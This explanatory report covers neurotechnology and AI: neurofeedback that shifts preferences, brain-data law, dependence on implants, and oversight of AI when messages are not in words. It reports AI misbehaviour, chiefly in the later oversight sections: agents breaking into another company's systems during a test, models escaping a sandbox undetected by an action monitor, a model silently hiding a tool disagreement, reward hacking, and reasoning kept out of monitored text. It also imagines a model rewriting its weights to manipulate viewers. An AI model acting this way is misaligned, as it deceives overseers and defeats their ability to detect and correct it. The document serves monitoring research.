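4. For 12 people, the disc grew when their activity resembled liking. For another 12, it grew when their activity resembled disliking.

The first group came to like the faces more, and the second group less. Ratings of other neutral faces, which hadn't appeared in the training, didn't change significantly. Neither did the ratings of six people who saw the same displays without the feedback. When the researchers explained the experiment afterward, participants could only guess which group they had been in.

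*Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance* (2016) describes a similar experiment with ten people. The experiment changed how confident they felt about their answers but not how accurate the answers were. Someone who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate would be easier to mislead.

These groups are small, but both results fit the definition of influence that bypasses judgement. Shibata's participants saw only the faces and a green disc. The effect came from reading their brain activity and rewarding them, so a device that never stimulates the brain could still be used to manipulate. Doing this secretly would be hard, though, because participants lay in a scanner over three days and worked at the task for money.

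A feedback loop can also work through words. A chatbot can detect that an argument has failed and try another. Mouse movements already give some indication of which answers people prefer, and brain signals would add reactions that people can't easily hide. The third premise is therefore a good reason to worry about systems that measure reactions and have a goal of their own, whether they reply in sentences or pictures.

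### Stimulation, mood and choice

Deep brain stimulation sends current through electrodes deep in the brain and is an established treatment for the movement problems of Parkinson's disease. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024), a systematic review, lists depression, mania, psychosis, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and hypersexuality among the most common psychiatric problems reported afterwards. Some of the studies it covers suggest that patients' impulse control improved.

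It is difficult to tell how much of this comes from the electrical current, because surgery can damage tissue and doctors usually reduce a patient's medication afterwards. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (2026) cites a 12-month study in which the reduction in medication largely explained an early improvement in compulsive behaviour. Other patients developed addictive behaviour for the first time after surgery, possibly because their electrodes were misplaced or their medication remained too high.

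Switching the stimulator on and off in the same person gives a cleaner comparison. *In Parkinson’s disease dopaminergic medication and deep brain stimulation* found that, in 20 patients, stimulation and medication together made people more likely to act too quickly. The combination had no detectable effect on how much evidence patients gathered before deciding, or on whether they would wait for a larger reward.

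Ultrasound can affect choices without surgery. In *Non-invasive ultrasonic neuromodulation of the human nucleus accumbens impacts reward sensitivity* (2025), 26 healthy adults played a learning game after receiving ultrasound aimed at a deep brain area involved in reward, ultrasound aimed at another area, or no ultrasound. Stimulating the reward area changed how quickly they learned from rewards and how often they repeated rewarded choices. Farboud, Kop and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid modulation of choice behavior by ultrasound*, report that stimulating a brain area that controls eye movements also affected choices.

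All of these interventions change how someone decides, such as how quickly or how readily they repeat a success, without implanting a particular opinion. They might still be useful to a manipulator who controlled the timing. For example, a device could make rewards more compelling whenever its owner opened a certain shopping app, which wouldn't require any knowledge of how the brain represents the products. Nobody has shown that this would work.

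niplav argues that people would be poorly defended against such interference. The brain, niplav writes, is "not designed to withstand adversarial interaction on the neural level", whereas people's ancestors had to deal with manipulative talk all the time. Even a connection limited to a few bits and one brain region might therefore be risky if it could stimulate the brain.

This is an argument from evolution, and niplav offers no experiment to support it. The first half seems right, since brains never had electrical interference to evolve defences against. A patient whose stimulator makes them reckless may just feel like taking more risks. But poor defences make an attack easy only if the attacker knows what to do, and researchers have no map of beliefs or loyalties in the brain. For now, people's main protection is that nobody knows how to write anything so specific into one, and better maps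 would weaken that protection.

### A misleading view inside the model

An AI system can also manipulate someone through a display that is supposed to protect them. niplav imagines a person using tools that display what is happening inside a model. If the model understood both the tools and human psychology, it could change its own weights so that the display showed something designed to affect the viewer. For example, the display might suggest that the model was suffering because it couldn't interact freely with the world.

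A model would need unusual access to rewrite its own weights deliberately. But developers could accidentally produce a misleading display by training a model until its display looked reassuring, because the training might change what the tool detects without changing the model's behaviour. People may also find a display more convincing than a statement. Most users know that a chatbot that says it is in pain learned to write such sentences from people, but a rising chart labelled "distress" looks like a measurement, even though someone had to choose the label.

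### What brain data gives away

Mental privacy is a person's control over what others can learn about their mind. How much a recording reveals depends heavily on the device. An implant in the speech area can pick up some silent counting and rehearsing, but it can't follow a train of thought. Shibata's fMRI decoder was trained on a day of scans from each person, and its estimates of how much they liked a face were accurate enough to be used to change their preferences.

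Consumer headsets use EEG, which reveals much less. Li and colleagues compare their system with decoders that try to reconstruct what a person is looking at from EEG. On one test, the best system's reconstructions were closer to the right picture than to a wrong one 76 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. EEG therefore does reveal some information about what a person sees, but the test used pictures from a known collection in a laboratory and doesn't show that a headset can find out a password or a political opinion.

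A poor decoder can still do harm. An employer who believes a headset's attention score may punish a worker who was concentrating. A decoder with a strong language prior could produce a fluent sentence that its user never thought, and the user would have trouble proving it wrong. Stored recordings, such as those from a sleep study, raise another problem because later decoders may extract information that nobody could read when the person consented.

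### Could neural interfaces entrench a dictatorship?

Rafferty (2021; first version 2020) argues that brain-computer interfaces could make global totalitarianism more likely. He calls them an existential risk factor, meaning something that raises the chance of a permanent catastrophe without necessarily causing one. A government might use them to read brain activity and detect opposition before anyone acted on it, and might also use them to suppress that opposition through brain stimulation, which together would leave it with little to fear from its own people.

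An early reply was that this requires a cheap, widely used device that can both read and stimulate the brain in detail. Such a device would probably need surgery, and regulators could restrict implants to medical use. The reply still looks strong in 2026, when Neuralink's patients number in the dozens. A government that could force brain surgery on its whole population would already have most of the control that Rafferty fears, and it could find dissidents much more cheaply with phones, cameras and AI that reads messages.

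But a dictator may not need to monitor everyone. Coups usually come from insiders, and a ruler could demand implants or regular scans from a few hundred generals and ministers. This would require much the same technology as Shulman's proposal for verifying a treaty, and uncooperative officials would be as much of a problem. Even so, a device that couldn't read officials' loyalty might frighten them into obedience if they believed it could.

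### The law in late 2026

The broadest statement of principles is UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2025). CADE's *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology* reports that the Recommendation urges governments to protect mental privacy and prevent misuse by companies and employers. The Recommendation also warns about products that influence behaviour or encourage dependency. It isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* notes, so its effect depends on what each country does.

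Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that the law protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its EEG headsets. The case shows that a court can enforce such a right against a foreign company, though the plaintiff was a determined customer who had helped to promote the amendment.

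The United States has no federal law specifically on brain data, but Colorado and California added it to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut did so in 2025. The definitions differ. Colorado's covers neural data only if someone uses it, or intends to use it, to identify a person, so it could leave out data that a company uses only to learn what an anonymous user likes. California's has no such condition. It would cover a preference decoded from EEG, but it excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, such as the same preference inferred from mouse movements.

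These state laws mostly concern the collection and use of data. The European Union's AI Act also deals with influence. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, and its preamble says brain-machine interfaces could make such manipulation easier. The ban applies only if the system seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. An invisible alteration that made 2 per cent more shoppers choose one shampoo would probably not be banned.

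The Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A school therefore can't use an AI tutor that detects boredom from pupils' faces. The ban doesn't cover a companion app that does the same to an adult at home, although the company has to tell users that the app infers their emotions. It also doesn't cover emotions inferred from what people type, which may be a chatbot's main source of information about its users' moods.

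## Dependence and the authorship of messages

Someone who comes to rely on a device and then loses it can end up worse off, even if nobody used the device to manipulate them. People with neural interfaces can depend on the device for an ability they have lost, on the company that maintains it, and on an AI system that helps them decide what to think or say.

Dependence often simply comes with a benefit. People who wear glasses depend on them, but they would see no better if they had never owned a pair, and any optician can supply new ones. Dependence does more harm when losing the aid leaves someone worse off than before they had it, when only one supplier can keep it working, or when the aid replaces an ability they would have wanted to keep.

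Some brain stimulators are unlike glasses in this way. *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access* (Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that symptoms can return worse than before when stimulation stops. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) describes a few people with Parkinson's disease who nearly died after losing their implants.

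### Relying on a speech implant

Casey Harrell, the man with ALS who uses a speech implant at home, writes through the implant, "I cannot fathom my life without it" (Harrell and Card, *Living life through a brain-computer interface*). Before he had it, he needed an almost silent room and someone to translate, who could convey only a fraction of what he wanted to say. Now he can read to his daughter and join in when she has a noisy friend round.

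He still needs his wife to start the computers, clean the skin around the sockets on his head and plug him in. But he now relies on the implant for much of what he once needed other people to do, which seems an improvement. Card and colleagues report that he used the system for an average of 3.7 hours a day, on two to four days a week, when a researcher had to be there. Once his carers could set it up themselves, the average rose to 9.5 hours a day.

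Harrell calls his routine with the implant boring, and considers that a good sign in a product. He would like the system to be portable and wireless, and to turn brain activity directly into a voice. A privacy mode gives him some control over his data by letting him stop the recording. His account is encouraging, but he is one unusually committed user who describes the researchers as friends. Paradromics (2026) reports that the first user of its implant chose her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone, but a company's demonstration can't show how reliable a device will be in everyday use.

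### When the company stops

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. Its maker, NeuroVista, went bankrupt during the trial, as Saver and Saver (2026) recount in *Neural Implants*. Her husband offered to buy the implant, but the company refused, partly because the device contained proprietary parts. Surgeons removed it, although she badly wanted to keep it.

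For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the trial's 15 participants. Four said the device gave them more confidence or control. One of them, probably Leggett, said "it became me". A fifth said the device was "always beeping and always red", which made her feel ill all the time, and she became depressed. The sixth ignored the warnings. *Narrative Devices* argues that Gilbert and colleagues took too narrow a view of how such information affects people's identities.

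*Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* quotes Leggett as later saying that she and the device "became one". *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) followed a participant over six years. It reports lasting trauma after the device was removed and suggests that the removal may have infringed her rights.

One case can't show how common this is, or how much of the harm came from losing part of herself rather than from losing the warnings. Vooijs and colleagues found that 83 of 100 publications on removing implants cited medical complications, while only seven discussed identity. Most of the studies of psychological effects lacked a proper assessment from before the operation. But losing the warnings would be a serious harm even if the device had never felt like part of her.

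Other companies have left far more people without support. Russo's *Help in a technological no-man's land* describes three such companies, and Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'* describes Second Sight, which made retinal implants.

| Company | Purpose of the implant | Users | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroControl | Restoring hand grasp | 250 | Went out of business in 2001 |
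| Nuvectra | Relieving chronic pain | 3,000 | Went bankrupt |
| Autonomic Technologies | Relieving cluster headaches | Over 700 | Ran out of money in 2019 |
| Second Sight | Giving blind people crude vision | Over 350 | Began phasing out the implant in 2019 |

One Second Sight user, Ross Doerr, told Science Friday that "lifetime support means the life of the company making the promise". Another user, Jeroen Perk, had an Argus II implant, and some of his equipment failed in November 2020. Patient Safety Learning quotes him as saying that he then had "no vision, no Argus, and no support".

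People with Autonomic Technologies implants couldn't adjust them without the company's protected software. Saver and Saver say that another company eventually bought the rights and restored access. This may have been too late for many people, since Russo reports that most of the devices had stopped working long before. One user, an electrical engineer, kept his own working.

Support for a brain implant can end even if the company behind it survives. Foulkes and colleagues say that people in trials of brain implants almost always lose maintenance when the trial finishes, and that US courts have so far recognised no general right to keep it. Carol Seeger's depression returned when the batteries in her experimental implant ran out and her insurer wouldn't pay, according to Sentinel Colorado. Replacing a battery can cost more than $15,000, and UNB reports that Seeger went four months without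 stimulation before a hospital helped. Participants may not expect to lose support. In one study that Saver and Saver cite, about a third couldn't remember any discussion of access after the trial, even within weeks of giving consent.

Foulkes and colleagues think brain implants deserve special treatment because they are invasive, meant to last a lifetime and "dependence-creating". Saver and Saver reply that other therapies raise similar problems, and that special rules might deter companies from developing implants. They still recommend that sponsors put money aside for care after a trial and that manufacturers adopt compatible parts. This seems a reasonable compromise. A fund could have paid for Leggett's batteries and monitoring, and compatible parts would make it easier for another company to take over.

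At present, rescuing an implant programme after its company fails depends largely on goodwill. Cavuoto, who edits a neurotechnology newsletter, points out that universities and hospitals kept the BrainGate2 programme going after the company Cyberkinetics failed. Harrell received his implant through that programme.

### Who wrote the sentence?

Software can also attribute words to users that they didn't choose. How far the words are the user's own depends on what the system does. Yang and colleagues distinguish between picking a candidate from a list, transcribing exact words and reconstructing a meaning. When a system reconstructs the meaning of a user's apology, a friend might object to the word "regrettable" even though the user may never have thought of it.

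Brad Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant, has ALS and can't speak. He used the chatbot Grok to expand his short replies to questions on X. When readers noticed how polished the replies were, he answered, according to CAFE, "I am responsible for the content, but I used AI to draft." Politicians take responsibility for speeches they didn't write, and Smith can do the same for his replies, provided he reads them before posting.

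Errors are harder to attribute to an author. Suppose a nurse asks Maya, who uses a speech implant, whether she has taken her evening tablets. Maya tries to say "I haven't taken them", but she is tired and the signal is weak, so the decoder relies more on its language prior and produces "I have taken them". A synthetic voice modelled on her own speaks the sentence, and the nurse doesn't give her the tablets.

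Maya was trying to say that she hadn't taken them. The decoder produced the opposite message only because it was a likely string of words, so the nurse acted on a statement that nobody made. If Maya had mumbled, the nurse would have asked her to repeat herself, but the clear voice gave the nurse no sign that the signal was poor.

The way a sentence goes out affects both the risk and the responsibility:

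| Method | What happens to Maya's sentence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| She releases it with a command | She can catch the mistake before the nurse hears it | Every sentence needs an extra step |
| She corrects it afterwards | The nurse hears the mistake, then the correction | The nurse may already have left |
| The system sends it automatically, with no review | The nurse hears only the mistake | Nobody may notice |

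If Maya releases the sentence without reading it, she bears some responsibility, like someone who signs a letter they haven't read. If the system speaks automatically, whoever designed it that way bears most of the responsibility, unless she chose the setting knowing the risk.

Checking sentences before sending them may take little time. Harrell averaged about 400 sentences on each day he used the system, so checking them all at two seconds each would take about 13 minutes a day. He rated nearly 8 per cent of his sentences as incorrect and left them uncorrected. If the system sent everything automatically, about 30 incorrect sentences would go out each day, along with others containing smaller errors.

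His system combines these methods. Words appear on the screen as the decoder produces them, so a friend watching may see a mistake before he fixes it. To put a sentence into an email, he has to select a button, usually with his eyes. This division is sensible because a friend in the room can ask what he meant. Selecting the button with his eyes also means a fault in the speech decoder can't put the sentence into an email by itself.

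An AI agent that acts on a decoded intention needs more care, because some actions are hard to undo. A simple rule is to ask for confirmation when:

p × L > c

Here p is the probability of a misreading, L is the loss from acting on it, and c is the loss from stopping to ask. Suppose p is 5 per cent and asking takes two seconds. If the agent dims the wrong lamp and the user needs five seconds to fix it, the expected loss is a quarter of a second, so the agent should act. If a mistaken email would take an hour to sort out, the expected loss is three minutes, so the agent should ask.

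Someone who confirms "pay the electrician" has authorised the agent to make the payment, but not to take out a loan to fund it. If the agent acts on an intention the person was still considering, the person hasn't authorised anything.

### Could an AI system be part of someone's mind?

The question of who wrote a message would look different if the software were part of the user. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that a mind can include things outside the head. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. They give four conditions:

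1. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he reads there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a person must have consciously accepted the information in a notebook for it to count as a belief, since people can acquire beliefs without doing so. Critics of the whole argument, including Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, object that being closely connected to a mental process doesn't make something part of it. Clark and Chalmers would answer that the skull is an arbitrary boundary for the mind if the notebook does the same job as memory.

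On their account, the same device can be part of one person's mind and not another's. The seizure warnings may have come close to being part of the mind of the participant who said the device became her, but not of the one who ignored them. Harrell's decoder is available for most of his day, yet he checks its sentences instead of accepting them automatically. Checking them makes the decoder less a part of his mind by these conditions, but a more reliable way to communicate.

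A general AI assistant could easily be available all day, but its answers depend on training that someone else chose, whereas Otto wrote his own notebook. The user also can't have already accepted an answer they have never seen. The assistant's owner can change the model overnight, which is like rewriting Otto's notebook while he sleeps. A user who knows this has good reason not to trust the assistant automatically.

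Having a separate owner or separate goals wouldn't necessarily rule an assistant out, because Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's beliefs might play the notebook's role for their partner. An assistant that only stored and retrieved the user's own notes would come closest. An assistant that formed opinions for the user would fail the last condition, and would meet the third condition only if the user stopped questioning it.

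Clark and Chalmers also suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. This strengthens Leggett's complaint, because removing her device would then be more like injuring her than repossessing property. It gives little support to Musk's hope that AI will become a layer of the user's mind, since an AI that was part of someone's mind could still have been trained to serve the interests of whoever owns it.

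### Does a richer channel add dependence?

People can already become too dependent on an AI assistant they use through a keyboard. A neural interface might make this worse by letting them skip putting a question into words, a step in which people sometimes find that they know the answer. It could also make it harder to switch assistants. Switching chatbots takes a minute, but changing implants may require surgery, and a new decoder would have to learn the user's brain activity. If one company supplied both the implant and the assistant, a user who relied on the implant to speak might put up with a bad assistant to keep that ability.

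These are reasons to expect more dependence, but there is little evidence either way. Harrell's hours of use show that he relies on the implant to communicate, but they don't show whether he relies on AI to form his opinions. Smith's use of Grok shows that people can combine an implant with a chatbot, but he could have got the same help through any other device he could type with.

The seizure-warning implant suggests that people can become strongly dependent on a channel that carries little information. It indicated only how likely a seizure was, through lights and sounds on a handheld device. It mattered so much to one participant because it let her bake or shower safely, and nothing else gave her that warning.

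In a direct test, volunteers would use the same assistant through either a keyboard or a wearable neural interface for several months, and researchers would then compare how well each group planned and wrote without the assistant. The volunteers should be healthy, because taking the interface away from someone who can't otherwise speak would repeat the harm done to Leggett.

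## Overseeing AI when messages are not in words

Someone who depends on an AI system may be slow to notice that it has gone wrong, so it helps if other people can check its work. The worry that non-linguistic channels would make this harder rests on three premises:

1. Oversight relies on messages that other people can read, keep and quote.
2. Messages that aren't in words are harder to read.
3. They are also more efficient, so people and companies will want to use them.

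If all three are true, oversight will weaken as these channels spread. The closest evidence comes from communication between AI systems, because companies already run teams of AI agents that message each other, while very few people have a neural interface.

An incident in July 2026 supports the first premise. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, along with a message board. OpenAI estimated that its current monitor, which reads this kind of reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but the monitor wasn't running at the time.

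People can also oversee an AI by checking its results. AlphaProof can't explain why it proposes a lemma, but Chiatti and colleagues point out that the proof language Lean guarantees that AlphaProof's finished proofs are correct. This works because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a valid proof. Nobody can write an equally exact check for a task like "test our security without harming anyone", so for most open-ended work people still need to know what the system was trying to do.

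### Messages made of numbers

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When one model sends another a text message, it has to produce the tokens one at a time, and the receiver then has to convert them back into internal activity. Liu (2026), in *Beyond tokens*, surveys 18 methods that skip some or all of this by passing the numbers directly. Most of them send one of these:

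| What the sender passes on | What it contains | What the receiver needs |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | The numbers that stand for tokens at a model's input | A compatible input format |
| Hidden states | The activity after one of the model's layers, including some of its intermediate work | A similar design, or a learned translation |
| Key-value cache | The stored results that a model looks back at as it reads and writes | A compatible model, or a learned translation |

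The cache is the richest of the three. A model that receives one can continue as if it had read everything the sender read.

Numbers can convey a model's uncertainty when a single word would leave it out. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 60 per cent and "Lyon" 40 per cent. If it sends only the likelier word, the receiver can't tell that the sender was unsure. A method called CIPHER instead sends a weighted average of the two words' embeddings, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The sender could also write "probably Paris, possibly Lyon", but that takes more tokens.

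Liu calculates that a token carries at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. Like some claims about brain implants, this comparison is about the channel's capacity, which can exceed the amount of information the sender needs to convey. If the receiver only needs to know which of four answers is right, the useful message is 2 bits in either format.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that human language is a poor fit for systems that work in numbers, though they accept that it helps people oversee them. Several later experiments found substantial gains from dropping it:

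- Liao, Smieszek and Ge (2026), in *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems*, cut the number of tokens that a group of agents wrote by 53 to 80 per cent. The agents worked 1.16 to 2.78 times as fast as agents that exchanged text.
- Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, got the receiving model to start its answer up to 12.2 times sooner than with text. Its accuracy rose by up to 8.6 percentage points, but that comparison was with the receiver working alone.
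- *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) connected different models. In one setting, its method was more accurate than text on three benchmarks for all six pairs of models, with less estimated computation.

A gain in accuracy doesn't show that the receiver used the message. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested whether the receiver used the message by replacing it with a cache from a different question. Researchers can test a brain decoder in a similar way, by swapping recordings between sentences.

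The first test showed that a cache can carry a message. It used questions that the receiver couldn't answer alone. The sender saw four made-up facts, and the receiver had to choose between four answers without seeing the facts. With the right cache, one model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. It got only 23 to 25 per cent right when the cache contained irrelevant facts, which is about what guessing would give.

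On ordinary benchmarks, which the receiver could often solve alone, the wrong cache usually worked about as well as the right one. For one family of models, Cheng and colleagues showed that any benefit from the right cache was smaller than 2.8 percentage points, the gain over text that the system's designers had reported. On a set of medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but using another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. This may be because the zeros disrupted the receiver, while any normal-looking cache let it work properly.

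The third premise is therefore well supported for speed but less so for accuracy. Vectors are also harder to use than text, because both models usually need compatible designs and the engineers need access to the models' internal activity, which companies rarely give each other. Liu expects text to remain better for communication between organisations and wherever people need to check the messages. The pressure to abandon text is strongest among agents that belong to one company and work closely together. It is much weaker between a person and an AI system, because the person's thinking limits the speed of the exchange.

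Liu describes a compromise in which agents use vectors for intermediate messages and text for final answers and justifications, so users could still read what they normally read. But the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in needed the intermediate messages, and they might have learned very little from a polished final report.

### Reasoning that people can read

A model can also leave its reasoning out of the text without sending vectors to anyone. Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they act or answer. If a model plans to cheat and writes the plan down, another program can read it and raise an alarm. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations, calls this a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety.

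According to Korbak and colleagues, a model might write down its plans either because it needs to or because it just tends to. The need comes from the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading models. While a transformer works on one token, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. To use a late layer's result in an early layer, the model has to write a token and read it back. A long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text, much as most people need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers.

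The tendency is less dependable. Someone who mutters while doing easy sums can stop muttering and still get the right answers. Even when a model has to write something, the text might not be understandable. Models usually write understandable reasoning because they learned from human writing, but Korbak and colleagues expected several developments to weaken this:

- More training that rewards only correct answers could let the reasoning drift away from ordinary language.
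- Training the reasoning to look good could make it a less accurate account of how the model reaches its decisions.
- New designs could let models do long reasoning entirely in numbers.

They recommended that companies measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

By December 2026, AI models clearly had less need to write out their reasoning. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without doing so. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do this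 over tens of thousands of words. That test doesn't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Monitoring a model's actions cannot fully replace reading its reasoning. In an AISI simulation, models tried to escape a restricted computing environment while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected environment, 45 per cent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and it still refused in 64 per cent of all trials. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

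Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on AISI's tests, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that oversight matters more because developers still can't guarantee that their systems will behave as intended. AISI still finds monitors useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

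Developers may be able to slow the shift toward unreadable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a training method that made models' reasoning more useful to monitors in several settings. The paper distinguishes three kinds of failure: the reasoning omits the relevant information, the reasoning includes it in a form nobody can understand, or the information is clear but the monitor draws the wrong conclusion. The gains might not survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade monitoring, but they show that unreadable reasoning isn't inevitable.

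### Readable text can mislead

One objection to this worry is that text was never a reliable guide to what a model is doing. Researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the answer to a sum and had it check the answer with a tool, which they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the disagreement, so a reader would have wrongly concluded that the tool had confirmed the answer.

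Records can also be false. Henry reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found small successful alterations in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, and couldn't rule out having missed others. This weakens the case for relying on text alone, but text was still useful because the investigators could read the remaining passages, compare them and look for contradictions. That would have been much harder with caches.

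Text can even pass traits from one model to another without readers being able to see them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a language model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained a fresh copy of the original model on those lists, it named the owl as its favourite animal about 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. The lists never mentioned owls, and other language models couldn't reliably detect the trait in them.

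The effect usually required both models to have started out the same. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a mathematical result. If two models start with the same weights, a small training step that makes one imitate the other's output, on any subject, also tends to move its weights towards the other's. The numbers are therefore more like measurements of the first network, which a very similar network can use to copy part of it, than like a secret message about owls.

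This is a strong objection to the idea that people can make training data safe by reading it. It is a weaker objection to ordinary written messages, because the trait passed between the models through training, and a model that only read the lists didn't acquire it.

### Translating activity into text

Since text can mislead, overseers may also want to inspect the numbers inside the model, a non-linguistic channel that can strengthen oversight. For example, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect a signal in a model's activity when the model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models, says the probes work in real time.

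A probe detects only what its designers chose in advance. Other methods let people ask open-ended questions. *LatentQA* trains one model to answer questions about another model's activity. It uses examples for which researchers already have answers, but nobody has such answers for a model's unspoken thoughts.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one by translating in both directions:

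1. One copy of the model receives the activity at a single token and describes it in words.
2. A second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activity.
3. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

They score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction)/(average squared distance from the mean activity)

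A system that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the activity's average squared distance were 10 from the mean and 3 from the reconstructions, the score would be 0.7. The team's systems scored 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions captured most of the variation but left out a substantial part.

The two copies could in principle get a high score by inventing a private code. But paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the scores only slightly, which suggests that the information was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

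Editing a description can also change what the model does. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the description of its activity suggested that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers, and used the difference between them to steer the model. This worked about half the time, and the model then usually ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This result is good evidence that the description captured a real plan, though not all of it.

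The descriptions also contain false details. One listed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" as part of the text, but the phrase wasn't there. Broad themes were more accurate than details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they can't check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way. The translator can produce a fluent sentence that the signal doesn't support, as can a brain decoder with a strong language prior.

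These translations have still been useful. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in 16 per cent of trials of one safety test, the translations showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was below 1 per cent for conversations with real users, so the translator is unlikely to be adding such signs indiscriminately. In another experiment, an AI auditor tried to find a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. It succeeded in only 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with the translations, but in less than 3 per cent without them.

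Translation also takes a lot of computation, because the translator writes hundreds of tokens about the activity at each token. At 300 tokens each, describing one layer's activity over a 1,000-token passage would take 300,000 tokens. If engineers adapted the method to vector messages and translated everything, they would lose the time they had saved by dropping text. They could translate only a sample, but they might miss something.

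Inspecting individual neurons is a simpler method that may help, and it requires no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than programs trained to detect it. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models. The cases studied included subliminal learning.

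In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that can help within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy tools that inspect a model's activity directly. One such tool translates the activity into text, but in May 2026 Anthropic considered this too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

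The second premise, that vectors are harder to read than text, is therefore true for now. This gap may narrow as tools for reading vectors improve and models write down less of what they compute. Developers could also make these tools unreliable by training models until the translations look harmless, as they could with any other display of a model's computation.

### Letting a colleague check

Even a perfect translation of an AI system's messages is little help for oversight if only one person sees it. Suppose an AI system proposes raising the water pressure in one district of a town overnight, and Lena, who manages the town's water supply, receives and approves the proposal through a neural interface. Her colleague Tom can later find a log of signals and perhaps a decoder's estimate of what they meant. He can't tell whether Lena understood the proposal or whether the system carried out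 the plan it had described to her.

If the system puts the proposal in writing, Tom can read it beforehand and point out that the district has old pipes. If Lena would miss one harmful proposal in ten and Tom one in five, only 2 per cent would get past both of them, provided their mistakes are independent. They may not be, especially if both rely on the same AI-written summary. But Tom can help even if he knows no more than Lena, because a system that has adapted its approach to her reactions hasn't necessarily adapted it to his.

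Lena could also approve the plan in an unrecorded phone call, so private communication isn't unique to neural interfaces. Organisations deal with this by requiring important instructions in writing, and they could apply the same rule here. Lena might explore ideas with the system through any channel she liked, but it could act only on a written version that she and Tom had approved. That version has to be the authorisation itself, because a summary made afterwards might leave out part of what the system had proposed.

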